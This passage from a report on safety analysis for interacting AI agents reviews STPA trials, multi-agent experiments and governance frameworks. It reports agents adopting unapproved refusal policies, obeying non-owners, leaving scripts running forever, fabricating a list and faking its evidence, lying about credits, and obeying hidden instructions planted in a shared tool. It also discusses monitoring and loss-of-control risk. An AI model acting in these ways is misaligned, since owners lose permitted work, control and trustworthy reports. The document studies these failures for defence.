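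Doug and Mira also made each other more cautious. A researcher had asked each of them separately to move a file. Doug refused, but Mira complied. When their owner reminded them to deal with their email, both posted summaries of their work in a shared channel. Doug read Mira's summary and warned that the request looked like an attempt to probe their file systems. Mira agreed and announced that it would refuse such requests in future.

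The researchers found no lasting record of this new policy in Mira's memory files, so Mira might not have followed it once it could no longer see the conversation. The owner had not approved the change either. The change was sensible, but an agent could persuade another in the same way to stop doing something its owner needed.

Agreement between agents can also be misleading. Doug and Mira both received an email with the claim that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts. Both correctly rejected it, and each treated the other's judgement as support. But they had asked for confirmation through one of the accounts the impostor supposedly controlled. If the claim had been true, both checks would have failed for the same reason. A fault tree that treated the agents as independent safeguards would underestimate the risk of both failing.

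### Differences from aircraft

Messages between the two TCAS units at Überlingen could settle which aircraft would climb and which would descend, but they couldn't operate other systems, such as the landing gear. A language model receives instructions and information as one stream of text, and Shapira and colleagues argue that it can't reliably tell them apart. A reply from Flux was both feedback about the conversation and, in effect, an instruction to Ash to continue it. An analyst drawing an STPA diagram therefore has to treat every source of text that an agent reads as a possible source of commands. For example, the author of a shared document may be a controller even if no one has listed that person as a user.

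These agents also differ in that nobody can list their actions in advance, as Kopeikin's tables of combinations require. In the second loop test, a researcher asked Ash to keep monitoring a file, and Ash wrote two background scripts that would run forever. An analyst who had listed "read file", "write file" and "reply" would have missed this action. As with the unknown drone, the analyst can list effects instead, such as "uses up storage" or "keeps running after the task ends". An owner can also reduce the number of possible actions by removing tools, but this makes the agent less useful.

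The pilots at Überlingen knew who was giving each instruction, even if they didn't know which took priority. The OpenClaw agents often didn't know who was instructing them. Their instructions named an owner, but the model had no dependable way to verify who had sent a message. In tests, the agents carried out most requests from non-owners unless the request looked plainly harmful. A rule such as "the owner's instructions come first" is therefore useless unless software outside the model identifies the owner.

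### What a study without base rates can establish

Shapira's overview of the project counts ten security vulnerabilities and six cases of safe behaviour. These counts don't give a failure rate of ten in sixteen, because the researchers were looking for failures, switched approaches when one did not work, and did not document every unsuccessful attempt. The loop tests can't provide a failure rate either, because each was designed to be harder to escape than the one before.

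Shapira and colleagues compare their work to security testing, in which a single counterexample proves that a weakness exists. This makes the study useful for the last step of STPA, where an analyst needs scenarios that could happen. It is less useful for deciding which scenario to deal with first, because a company also needs to know how often each one occurs in normal use, and the study did not set out to measure rates.

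The case studies also can't show how the choice of counterpart affected the outcome. Nobody repeated the relay with Flux running on Claude, so it is unclear whether two copies of one model are more likely to prolong a conversation. Doug and Mira had the same model and owner but initially responded differently to the same request, so researchers would need many repetitions to attribute a difference to the model.

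### Experiments with mixed groups

Several experiments in 2026 varied the mix of models directly. The most ambitious is also the hardest to interpret. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, placed ten agents in a simulated town for 15 days, with rules against theft, violence and arson. In four worlds, all ten agents ran on the same model. The fifth mixed the four models. The table gives the share of actions that broke those rules:

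| Model | With nine others on the same model | In the mixed world |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

Akkil and colleagues interpret this as evidence that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the other agents around it. Grok's rate fell tenfold, but the all-Grok world ended within four days because every agent died, so the comparison is between a short, violent period and a much longer one. Claude's increase amounts to three violations in 8,168 actions. In the mixed world, the three Gemini agents had rates of 7.8%, 3.1% and 0.6%, a much larger spread than the difference between Gemini's two averages.

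Agents in one world also influence each other, so ten agents do not provide ten independent results. The researchers ran each world several times but report figures from one representative run, and they warn against causal conclusions. Even the total is uncertain, because their paper reports 237 violations in the mixed world, while *EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's own account of the study, reports 352 crimes.

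The results also depend on the measure. Agents in the all-Claude world committed no crimes, but the researchers confirmed 18 cases in which they lied about how many credits they had left. In the mixed world, the researchers confirmed 12 deceptions, none by a Claude agent. Mixing the models seems to have made the Claude agents more honest.

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) provides better evidence of cause and effect. It compares each team of three different models with a baseline, which is the average score of those models when each worked with two copies of itself. Most teams played ten times from different random starting points, and one played twenty times. All six mixed teams coordinated worse than their baselines, by an average of 3.3 percentage points, although their scores on basic tasks were mostly higher.

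If mixing made no difference and each team were equally likely to score above or below its baseline, there would be a 1 in 64 chance of all six scoring below it. The real chance is higher because some teams shared models. A team's results also changed when the same models swapped jobs, so part of the apparent effect of mixing may come from giving a model an unsuitable job. *Collective Emergent Alignment* (2026) reduces this problem by rotating which model receives which evidence.

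*Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (2026) isolates the effect of combining models more clearly, in a smaller experiment where groups of ten agents had to agree on a label. In one mixed group, the eight agents running on Qwen and TinyLlama settled on "sol", and the two running on Yi settled on "vel". This happened in all three runs under each of three rules for who interacted with whom. Groups of only Yi agents could coordinate, so the split was not due to Yi being generally unable to do so. As with DeepSeek in Lee's pricing markets, tests against copies of the same model could have missed the problem.

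These two experiments are evidence that mixing models can impair coordination, at least in the tasks they used. They don't show how large the effect would be for agents from different companies, because those agents would also differ in instructions, tools and goals.

Mixing models might still be useful if one agent could catch another's mistakes. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that agents from different model families agree less often than agents from the same family. But *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found shared blind spots among different models that were moved between roles in coding, hiring and peer review, so agents can disagree often and still miss the same error. If two companies' agents both approve a transaction, the second approval may therefore add less safety than it seems to.

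Communication between agents may matter as much as which models they use. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), allowing agents in single-model groups to communicate raised average cooperation from 59% to 92%, and Grok's cooperation from 4.5% to 95%. A company that tested such an agent only without communication would badly misjudge how it behaves when it can talk to other agents.

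*SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) offers a way to isolate this effect. It puts an agent in the same situation under three conditions: with a real message from upstream, with that message hidden, and with a placebo in the same format. The placebo is included because an agent may react to receiving any message, whatever it contains. The experiment covers 48 pairs of tasks, four models and five repetitions, for a total of 960 matched comparisons.

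A company could adapt this design without access to a counterpart agent's internals. It could record the counterpart's messages and replay them to its own agent, using messages from a copy of its own agent and a placebo for comparison. This would show how its agent reacts to a particular message, but not what the counterpart would have written next.

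## Trials of STPA, from conventional systems to AI agents

Replaying a counterpart's messages tests an agent in situations that somebody has already recorded, whereas hazard analysis is supposed to find dangerous situations that nobody has met yet. Leveson and Thomas claim that STPA found every scenario the older methods found, and more, and took much less time and money. They also write that some analysts studied systems that had had an accident, without being told about it, and only STPA revealed the cause.

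As evidence for STPA, Leveson and Thomas refer readers to presentations at MIT's own workshops on the method. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) summarises several published studies that also favour STPA. For a Japanese cargo spacecraft, STPA found all the causes the older methods had found, and others. For a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over the ocean, it produced 19 safety requirements missing from two official documents. But most such comparisons came from people who had created or helped develop STPA, so Sulaman and colleagues did their own.

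### One car safety system, two analysts

They chose a system that warns a driver of an obstacle ahead and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. One of the researchers had already analysed it with STPA. A second researcher then applied FMEA, working from the same documents without looking at the STPA results. Neither had a time limit. They did not measure their hours precisely, but estimated that the two analyses took about the same amount of time.

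| Hazards found by | Number |
|---|---|
| Both methods | 11 |
| STPA only | 11 |
| FMEA only | 8 |
| Either method | 30 |

The article's text gives 13 shared hazards and 9 found only by STPA, but its detailed list supports the figures above. Two of the STPA hazards are broad, and each corresponds to two FMEA entries, so 11 STPA hazards match 13 FMEA entries.

This result contradicts the claim that STPA finds everything the older methods find. The eight hazards that only FMEA found include an attacker's device posing as a sensor, and failures when control of the brakes passes between the car and the driver. It is especially surprising that STPA missed the handover failures, because they involve two controllers sharing the same brakes, and STPA is supposed to be good at finding such interactions.

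A defender of STPA could reply that some of the differences are only in the labels. For example, the STPA list contains incorrect input from the object detection system, caused by a faulty camera or radar, and the FMEA list contains errors in the radar and camera. The researchers counted these as two different hazards, though many analysts would treat them as one. Most of the entries are also missing or faulty signals, which Leveson and Thomas would classify as unsafe control actions or causes rather than hazards. Labelling is a weaker explanation for the handovers, because the closest STPA entry is a missing reset signal when the driver brakes, and the researchers matched that to something else.

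STPA explained in more detail than FMEA how each hazard could arise, including through delayed messages. Two of the hazards that only STPA found concerned interactions between components, while none of the FMEA-only hazards did, by the researchers' classification.

In FMEA, the analyst ranks hazards by scoring severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 5 and multiplying the scores. A failed handover to the driver scored 5 × 4 × 4 = 80. The attacker's device scored only 5 × 1 × 3 = 15, although it could be just as harmful, because the analyst considered an attack very unlikely. Sulaman and colleagues cite this as a case where the score misleads. STPA has no ranking step, so a company with 30 hazards and money to fix five would have to set priorities some other way. Sulaman and colleagues conclude that the two methods complement each other.

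### An experiment with students

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared fault trees, FMEA and STPA with more people. Neither Abdulkhaleq nor Wagner had invented STPA, but a member of their research group was developing software for it. They divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes and TCAS, the collision avoidance equipment involved at Überlingen. The students had two hours of training in each method and two hours to apply it. Each group then wrote a joint list of software safety requirements.

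| Average result | Fault tree | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of requirements | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of types of requirement | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Minutes taken | 88 | 94 | 116 |

STPA's lead in the share of requirements and the extra time it took were both statistically significant. The students found the three methods about equally easy to use and understand.

The three shares in the first row, which Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call recall, add up to 100%. If all three methods had found exactly the same requirements, each would have a true recall of 100%, for a total of 300%. A total of 100% means either that no two methods led to the same requirement or that the researchers counted duplicates separately. In the first case, STPA missed everything the other methods found, and in the second, the row measures only the lengths of the lists. Neither case supports the claim that STPA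 finds what the others find and more.

STPA also took 23% longer than FMEA, which doesn't support the claim that it takes less work. It still produced about 10% more requirements per minute, and the groups using it had nearly run out of time, so they might have found more in a longer session. The usual argument that STPA saves work is about large systems. An FMEA starts with every possible failure, including harmless ones. An STPA starts with hazards, and the analyst can stop looking for deeper causes after finding an effective remedy. Train doors and anti-lock brakes are too simple to test that argument.

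The TCAS exercise also had a limited scope. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner describe the equipment as a computer, antennas and a display in one aircraft. Their count of requirements doesn't show whether any group noticed that air traffic control might tell the pilots to do the opposite of what TCAS advised.

### Hindsight, analysts and the missing list

Hindsight weakens any test on a known accident, as it did in Kip Johnson's study of a Patriot incident. For example, anyone who has read about the Überlingen collision will ask whether TCAS or air traffic control takes priority, but might not have asked in 2001, before the collision.

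A blind test avoids this problem. *Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries* (2018), a set of slides by Thomas published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reports a blind test on a nuclear plant's flow control system. The system had caused trouble although no component had failed, and STPA identified the problem. This is a much better test than reanalysing a famous accident, but it is only one success, and Thomas, who reported it, co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*. Its value also depends on how many other problems the analysts listed, since a list of 500 possible causes is more likely to include the right one than a list of 20.

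Differences between analysts are another difficulty. In the study by Sulaman and colleagues, the researcher who used FMEA had 20 years' experience in industry, while the one who used STPA had about five years' in research. The eight extra FMEA hazards might therefore reflect the analyst's experience more than the method. Sulaman and colleagues suggest repeating the study with several teams of three or four analysts. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner reduced the problem by rotating their groups through the methods, but they had only three lists per method, all written by beginners.

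Even a large experiment with experts would lack a complete list of true hazards to check the answers against. Accidents reveal some omissions, but only after the harm, and a hazard may go unnoticed for years because the conditions for an accident never occur together.

The overlap between two independent lists can at least give a rough idea of how much both have missed. FMEA accounts for 19 of the 30 distinct hazards in the car study, and STPA also found 11 of those 19, or 58%. If STPA found the same share of all the hazards in the system, its 22 would imply a total of

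22 ÷ (11 ÷ 19) = 38

Both analysts would then have missed eight. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The calculation assumes that the two searches are independent and that every hazard is equally easy to find. In practice, obvious hazards tend to appear on both lists, which makes the estimate too low. Counting one hazard under two names makes it too high. The figure of 38 is therefore not reliable, but a company could still have two analysts work separately and compare their lists. If the lists hardly overlap, the analysts have probably missed many hazards.

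### An early adaptation to AI

Studies of STPA on AI have mostly tested whether analysts can apply it at all, which is easier to show than that it finds more hazards than FMEA. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) presents PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), a guideline for people without training in system safety. It is based on three case studies: a program that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a program that learns to set insulin doses for people with diabetes, and image generators that artists use to plan videos.

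The four steps of STPA needed few changes. The main change was to include a wider range of losses, since an AI system can harm people without injuring them. The lists for the three cases include loss of privacy, creative diversity and a doctor's reputation. Rismani and colleagues also drew three diagrams for each case, covering different stages of building and using the system. They found it hard to draw a boundary around a trained model alone, because its developers choose the data and the architecture but do not control what it learns.

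The sepsis program's alarm is feedback if doctors are free to ignore it, but it is in effect a command if the hospital requires a blood test whenever it sounds. In the second case, the program belongs above the doctor in the control structure. The program is the same in both cases, so an analyst can't tell which applies by examining its code. This problem also affects agents from different companies, and Flux's replies to Ash were ambiguous in the same way.

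Another finding was that one development team often collects a dataset and another later trains a model on it, with no way to report problems back. This is a form of separate design, but it happens before the system is in use. None of the three cases involves a counterpart agent.

Rismani and colleagues checked their results with experts and against earlier research, but not against what happened later when people used the systems. Four people tried a draft of the guideline, and their comments helped clarify its wording. The case studies therefore support the claim that analysts can use STPA on quite different kinds of AI, but don't show how many real hazards it finds.

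### From losses to rules for a calendar agent

A list of hazards is of limited use if the only remedy is to tell a language model to avoid them. Doshi and colleagues propose enforceable rules, which they illustrate with an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. Its three tools list events, change an event and send an email.

In their example, the user adds a medical appointment at noon, which conflicts with a meeting with a colleague. The agent offers to move the meeting to three o'clock, and the user agrees. The agent then mentions the appointment when it emails colleagues about the change. Every tool has worked correctly, but the agent has leaked the user's private information.

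Doshi and colleagues begin by asking what each person affected values, then reverse each value to get a loss. From there they derive requirements in ordinary language and, finally, rules that a program can check:

| | Privacy | Timely notice |
|---|---|---|
| **Loss** | Private information leaks | People learn of a change too late |
| **Requirement** | Emails contain only essential details of the event, unless the user authorises more | The agent promptly tells everyone attending about a change |
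| **Rule** | Information that is private from a person must not flow into an email to that person | One email to each person attending must directly follow every change |

The software that enforces these rules intercepts every tool call before it takes effect. It can block the call, allow it without asking the user, ask the user to confirm it, or require another action to follow. A simple policy would prevent the agent from sending any email after reading the calendar. That would protect privacy but make the agent nearly useless, so a company might instead hide unrelated events from the model before it writes the email.

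The software can apply the privacy rule only if it can identify private information. Doshi and colleagues therefore propose that tools carry labels for what they can do, whether their data are confidential and how far to trust their output. The labels would extend the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A company can probably trust the labels on its own tools, but somebody would have to certify those on tools from an open market.

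The test of the approach used a formal model and software that tries every possible sequence of steps up to a certain length. The software quickly found sequences that leaked private data, but found none once the rules were added, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify people. This is strong evidence about the model, but it doesn't show that the rules would work in a real calendar program, and nobody compared the predicted hazards with later incidents. The approach works best for agents with a narrow task, because an agent that can do almost anything has no clear list of requirements.

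The example has no counterpart agent, and adding one creates a hazard that the two rules don't cover. Suppose the colleague also has a calendar agent, made by another company, that follows the same rules. The user's agent moves the meeting to three o'clock and sends an email. The colleague is busy at three, so the colleague's agent moves the meeting back to noon and sends another email. That restores the original clash, so the user's agent moves the meeting again. Both agents follow the rules, notifying everyone after every change and revealing nothing private, but the meeting time is never settled.

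As in the exchange between Ash and Flux, either company could stop the loop alone. It could limit how many times its agent may move the same meeting before asking a person. The labels would also help, since a company could mark every message from another company's agent as untrusted and require confirmation before its agent acts on it.

### Three methods on one coding agent

Many of the controllers around a company's AI agent are people, who write policies, review its work and decide when to stop it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, from June 2026, applies three methods to this wider system. The agent writes code inside an AI company, and the danger is that people can no longer check, reverse or stop its changes in time to prevent serious harm. The researchers reconstructed a typical company from public documents, such as companies' safety frameworks and risk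 reports, and did not work inside a real one.

In the first method, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), the analyst works from a description of how a system is supposed to work, before the system is designed in detail, and checks whether every control loop is complete, whether somebody is responsible for each task, and whether the controllers coordinate. The second method is STPA. The third, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), describes a system as a set of activities that depend on one another. Each activity varies a little from day to day, and the analyst looks for ways these normal variations could combine to cause harm.

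| Method | Main findings |
|---|---|
| STECA | Published plans describe some controls without naming anyone responsible for them, including pausing the agent and reporting incidents. They name someone who can expand the agent's use but nobody who can reduce it. |
| STPA | An order to stop the agent may come too late, because the warning is slow to arrive or the decision takes too long. |
| FRAM | Several safeguards can go out of date together, because they depend on the same policies. A new model can also make the existing monitoring unsuitable overnight. |

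STECA revealed about 50 points where the published descriptions were incomplete or inconsistent. These are gaps in disclosure, and a company may well have someone in charge of pausing its agent without saying so publicly. But two of the unassigned tasks, assessing catastrophic risks and summarising them every quarter, correspond to legal duties, so outsiders have good reason to expect companies to say who is responsible for them.

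In the STPA result, overseers who recognise the danger and give the right order can still fail because they give it too late. Testing the AI model alone would not reveal this, because the delay is in the organisation around it. FRAM adds causes that build up gradually. Exceptions to a policy may each be sensible, but together they can leave the agent with more freedom than anyone intended.

The problem that the FRAM analysis found with new models would be worse with a counterpart agent, because the company could not update its monitoring before an upgrade it had not been told about.

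The study does not include a counterpart agent because it covers only one company. Its control structure also contains only one AI agent, so the analysis could not reveal hazards from messages between agents, such as those among OpenAI's agents a month later.

The researchers acknowledge several limits. They did not confirm that any of the hazards occur in practice, and they did not rank them because they had no frequency data. They expect that other analysts would draw different diagrams from the same documents. FRAM ideally requires watching people at work, but they had only descriptions of how the work should be done. The method also assumes that everyone is trying to do their job, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately works against its controls. They did not run an FMEA for comparison, so they can't show that STPA finds more.

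Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, offer a more general aid, a set of prompts about how AI could make each part of a control loop fail. They demonstrate it on an intelligence agency's use of AI agents to monitor chats. The demonstration is an exercise on paper with no later events to check it against, and the agents in it do not interact with another designer's agents. Barrett and colleagues state that they have not yet fully addressed systems with several AI agents or systems without a single controller. Both conditions usually apply when agents from different companies interact.

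### Language models as analysts

STPA involves a lot of repetitive work, so researchers have begun giving parts of it to language models. In the coding agent study, one model suggested loss scenarios and another grouped them. The researchers warn that this may have influenced which scenarios they considered, and describe the results as candidates.

The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* automates more of the method. A language model first lists the losses, hazards and controllers. Ordinary software then creates four blank entries for each action of each controller, one for each type of unsafe control action. Five controllers with four actions each would produce 80 entries. The model has to fill in every entry or explain why it doesn't apply. This prevents the model from skipping a listed action but, as with Kopeikin's tables, can't reveal any action missing from the list.

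The researchers tested the tool by having it analyse its own design. They had already derived 29 principles for such tools, 21 about the analysis and 8 about the machinery around it, such as keeping a log of every request to the model. They then counted how many of the principles came up in the tool's analysis:

| Models used | Principles about the analysis | Principles about the machinery |
|---|---|---|
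| Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 18 of 21 | 8 of 8 |
| A weaker pair | 12 of 21 | 3 of 8 |

The stronger models clearly covered more, but these scores don't measure accuracy. The researchers wrote the list of right answers themselves, and the tool's instructions included the principles. A program counted a principle as covered if the text contained certain words, so a vague mention could count as much as a useful finding. When a language model judged the text instead, it agreed only modestly with the program. The researchers also report that an earlier jump to full coverage disappeared when they repeated the test with fixed settings.

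Consistency between models is hard to measure too. Using models from five companies, the tool found between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. An early version that compared two models' analyses reported total disagreement because the models had given the same controllers different names. A better version, which looked for shared words, still missed many matches that a comparison by meaning found. The match rate differed by 43 to 61 percentage points depending on the comparison. Sulaman and colleagues had a similar problem with just two human analysts and 43 entries.

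The researchers repeated the self-analysis with a second, independently developed tool and got the same eight principles about the machinery. But the two tools did not interact, so the study included no counterpart agent. The researchers also did not check the predicted hazards against later incidents.

Hindsight is a bigger problem with language models than with people. A model may have been trained on the Überlingen investigation and could repeat its findings instead of analysing the accident. A fairer test would use accidents that happened after the model's training ended. Researchers could also invent a system with known hazards, including some that arise only between two companies' agents, then count how many the model finds and how many of its warnings are false.

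## Risk frameworks for agents run by different organisations

Finding a hazard is of little use unless someone can remove it. STPA assigns every safety constraint to a person or organisation able to enforce it, but when agents belong to different companies, it may not be obvious who that is. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) built a framework around this problem in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*. They prepared it at Gradient Institute, an Australian AI research organisation, for the Australian government's industry department.

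They sort systems into three tiers, according to the least governance that any two interacting agents have in common:

| Tier | Example | Who can apply controls |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance: one organisation governs every agent | A company's chatbot passes travel requests to the company's booking agent | The company |
| Federated governance: several organisations accept common rules | Several shops' agents sell through one online marketplace | Each shop for its own agent, and the marketplace for whatever passes between agents |
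| Open environments: agents meet with no central authority | A shopping agent buys from an unknown seller's agent | Each company for its own agent. Anything more depends on voluntary standards and public services, most of them immature |

An agent's tier depends on where a company uses it, not on how capable it is, and can change without the company noticing. For example, a customer-service agent built to talk to people leaves the first tier when a customer uses an agent to contact it.

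In consultations with online marketplaces, insurers and other companies, Reid and colleagues found that few organisations deliberately connect their agents yet. Even when an agent deals with outsiders, it is often dealing with a person. For example, Pactum's agents negotiate with suppliers on Walmart's behalf, but the suppliers' negotiators are still human. Much of the framework's second and third tiers is therefore a forecast.

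### One organisation governs every agent

Reid and colleagues illustrate the first tier with an invented case. A contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney and a nearby hotel for two nights. The chatbot looks up the dates and venue, then sends the booking agent a plain-language request that is accurate but omits the departure city and class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, so it buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport.

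The main remedy is a structured handoff, in which the chatbot fills in a form with fixed fields. If the departure field is empty, the booking agent stops and asks. The company can also tell its agents to ask instead of guessing, and log how each agent interpreted a request so that an investigator can find where an agent made an assumption. The company can do all of this without anyone else's permission.

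A form would not have prevented a failure in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several AI companies share a group chat and files. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Asked to look it up, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. The four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

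The false belief spread through a shared file, much as the trading programs in 2010 affected one another through the market. Using models from different companies did not prevent this. Labels showing who created each file, and on what evidence, might have stopped the belief from spreading. The experiment's operator could have added such labels because it ran the whole environment, and it eventually banned o3.

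### From the 2025 report to the 2026 framework

The institute's earlier work covered only this first tier. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, assumed that one organisation controlled how every agent was set up and used. They described six kinds of failure:

- Errors spread from one agent to the next.
- Messages lose information, or the recipient misreads them.
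- Agents built on similar models fail on the same input.
- Agents reinforce one another's mistakes instead of checking independently.
- Agents misjudge what other agents know or will do.
- Agents pursue goals that are sensible individually but lead to a poor joint result.

The 2025 report explained how to identify and analyse these failures, but left each organisation to decide which risks were acceptable and what to do about them. It focused mainly on validity, which includes whether a test measures what it is supposed to and whether the results hold in real use. Because no single method is reliable enough, Reid and colleagues recommended combining simulations, records of real operation, comparisons with a baseline, and red teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail. They also recommended testing in stages, with the potential for harm increasing only gradually.

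The 2026 framework makes the stages more concrete. A company starts in an isolated environment with few agents and few possible actions, and adds more of both as its confidence in the controls grows. The company also introduces faults, such as a missing agent or a corrupted message, to see whether the system contains them or makes them worse.

Testing how agents interact works less well when some of them belong to another organisation, because a company can't put those agents into its own test environment. Reid and colleagues suggest that organisations test their agents together. Otherwise a company has to simulate the other organisation's agent, and the results depend on the company's guesses about how that agent works.

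The newer framework also adds controls and identifies who can apply them. It reclassifies shared models and conformity as risk factors, which are conditions that make a failure more likely. Partly conflicting goals become a second-tier risk factor.

### Several organisations share rules

Two agents can misunderstand a complete form if their organisations define its fields differently. Suppose a manufacturer's agent orders parts with a deadline of Friday, meaning the day they must arrive. The supplier's agent takes the deadline as the day the parts leave the warehouse. The form is valid and each agent follows its own company's definition, but on Monday the production line has no parts. The aircraft signal "flaps extended" could cause the same confusion if two systems defined it differently.

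Reid and colleagues divide the controls for such a failure between three parties:

| Who can act | What they can do |
|---|---|
| Each company | Use structured messages, have agents ask about anything unclear, and log interpretations |
| The companies together, in their agreement | Define terms such as "deadline", require joint tests, and settle how to resolve disputes |
| The operator of the shared system | Reject messages in the wrong format, and provide a place for joint tests |

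Reid and colleagues acknowledge that checking the format doesn't reveal a difference in meaning, and they suggest that both agents also confirm the terms before they commit to a transaction. In the parts example, this would help only if the confirmation were more specific than the order. Both agents could confirm "deadline: Friday" and still disagree about what it means, but confirming "arrives at the factory by Friday" would expose the problem.

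A second example from Reid and colleagues concerns timing. A company authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers, and the negotiation takes several days. During that time, the company realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. If the seller were another department, a manager could cancel the order, but an outside seller may already have shipped the goods. The buyer could have prevented this on its own by making its agent check the limit again just before committing. A cooling-off period would also help, but only the marketplace can impose one on both sides.

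The marketplace has an even larger role when companies profit from the failure, as the petrol stations did when their margins rose. Reid and colleagues propose that the marketplace monitor prices across all sellers and suspend agents whose prices rise together. It would first need to rule out innocent explanations, such as a higher wholesale cost.

### No central authority

In the third tier, a company may not know how many parties it is dealing with. Suppose a seller's agent with no trading history registers four identities. The first three report good experiences with the fourth, so a buyer's agent that checks the fourth's reputation finds three favourable reports. This is a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many. It works because the reputation system counts identities without verifying who controls them.

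Fake identities are easy to create. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers found only about 17,000 human owners for more than 1.5 million agents, an average of roughly 90 each. These figures don't show how many owners used their agents to deceive anyone.

The best remedy is to tie every identity to a verified person or organisation, so that the reputation system can disregard ratings that owners give themselves. A buyer can't do this alone, because sellers and reputation systems must accept the same identity service. The technical standards exist, but Reid and colleagues found no widely trusted issuer. They compare this gap to the one that Let's Encrypt filled for websites by issuing free security certificates. Mastercard's Agent Pay partly solves the problem for card payments. Since January 2026, it has let Australian merchants and banks recognise purchases made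 by an agent. This identifies the buyer's agent but doesn't tell the buyer whether the seller is honest.

Until such services exist, the buyer can treat every counterpart as potentially hostile and limit what its agent may spend and do, so that a dishonest seller can cause little damage. This makes the agent less useful, because it will also have to turn down good offers from honest sellers it doesn't know.

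Hazards in open environments can also spread between agents that never interact with each other. Reid and colleagues describe a public tool, such as a market data service, that many companies' agents use. An attacker alters it so that its answers contain hidden instructions, which some agents obey and others pass on in their summaries. The tool's publisher can sign each release, the directory that lists the tool can withdraw it, and each company can have its agent treat the tool's answers as data rather than instructions. But nobody can stop the spread everywhere at once, and it is unclear whether an operator that tried would have legal protection for the disruption it caused.

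### Seven risk factors

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Hammond and colleagues, classifies failures by the agents' goals instead of by who governs the agents. Agents with the same goal may miscoordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that should compete may collude. The paper also lists seven risk factors, which can overlap, and the list may be incomplete. The last column of the table below gives a hazard analysis question for each factor.

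| Risk factor | Meaning | Question for the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents have information that others lack | What would the counterpart need to know to act safely? |
| Network effects | A small change in some agents or their links changes the whole group's behaviour | What happens if a widely used model or tool changes? |
| Selection pressures | Training or competition favours harmful behaviour | Which behaviour will companies reward and copy? |
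| Destabilising dynamics | Agents adapt to one another in a feedback loop | Could an agent be reacting to the effects of its own actions? |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make promises that others can rely on | What happens if the counterpart breaks the agreement? |
| Emergent agency | A group has abilities or goals that no member has | What could the agents do together that none could do alone? |
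| Multi-agent security | Interaction creates new ways to attack | Could one compromised agent give access to the others? |

Hammond and colleagues also tested a simple form of miscoordination. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, now a very old model, to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and another to pull over to the left, following an Indian convention. Together, the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. The researchers chose conventions that conflict, so the failure rate is not an estimate for real roads. The result illustrates how two rules can be unsafe together even though each would work if everyone followed it.

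An analyst using STPA could also find this hazard, by comparing the directions the two cars move. STPA is less useful for selection pressures. A control structure shows who can command whom at a given time, but not that companies will copy whichever pricing agent earns the most. An analyst who asks the seven questions is more likely to consider how competition could make a hazard worse over several years.

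### A smart grid, from first action to blackout

In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), of the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, look for hazards by drawing scenarios in a notation they developed. Structure diagrams show how people and programs inform, instruct or affect one another, with a special line for agents that coordinate through a change in their environment. Process diagrams show the order of events and how later events feed back into earlier ones.

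Their most detailed scenario is an invented smart grid, an electricity network in which AI agents help balance supply and demand. Homes have solar panels and batteries. Companies pool many homes into "virtual power plants" and sell their combined capacity, while other agents help run the national grid and its links to other countries.

The first danger is a price bubble in the electricity market. Trading agents treat a weather forecast as a reason to buy, and the price rises slightly. Agents that follow trends buy too, and trade press reports of the rise prompt more buying. The price stops reflecting the cost of generation, until an unexpected event or profit-taking causes a crash. Darius and colleagues' example of the first signal is good weather for renewable energy, which is odd because a larger supply would normally lower the price. A forecast of calm, cloudy days would be a more natural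 start, and the later steps would be the same.

A longer sequence ends in a blackout:

1. Agents that manage demand and forecast supply adapt to local conditions, without any overall coordination.
2. To work together over limited communication links, they develop compressed signals of their own.
3. People can't read the signals, and because the signals keep changing, security software can't establish what normal traffic looks like.
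4. An attacker learns the signals and sends false ones. A small malfunction could have a similar effect.
5. The agents act on the false signals, and their coordination breaks down.
6. Failures spread back and forth between the power network and the communication network that controls it, until hospitals, transport and homes lose electricity.

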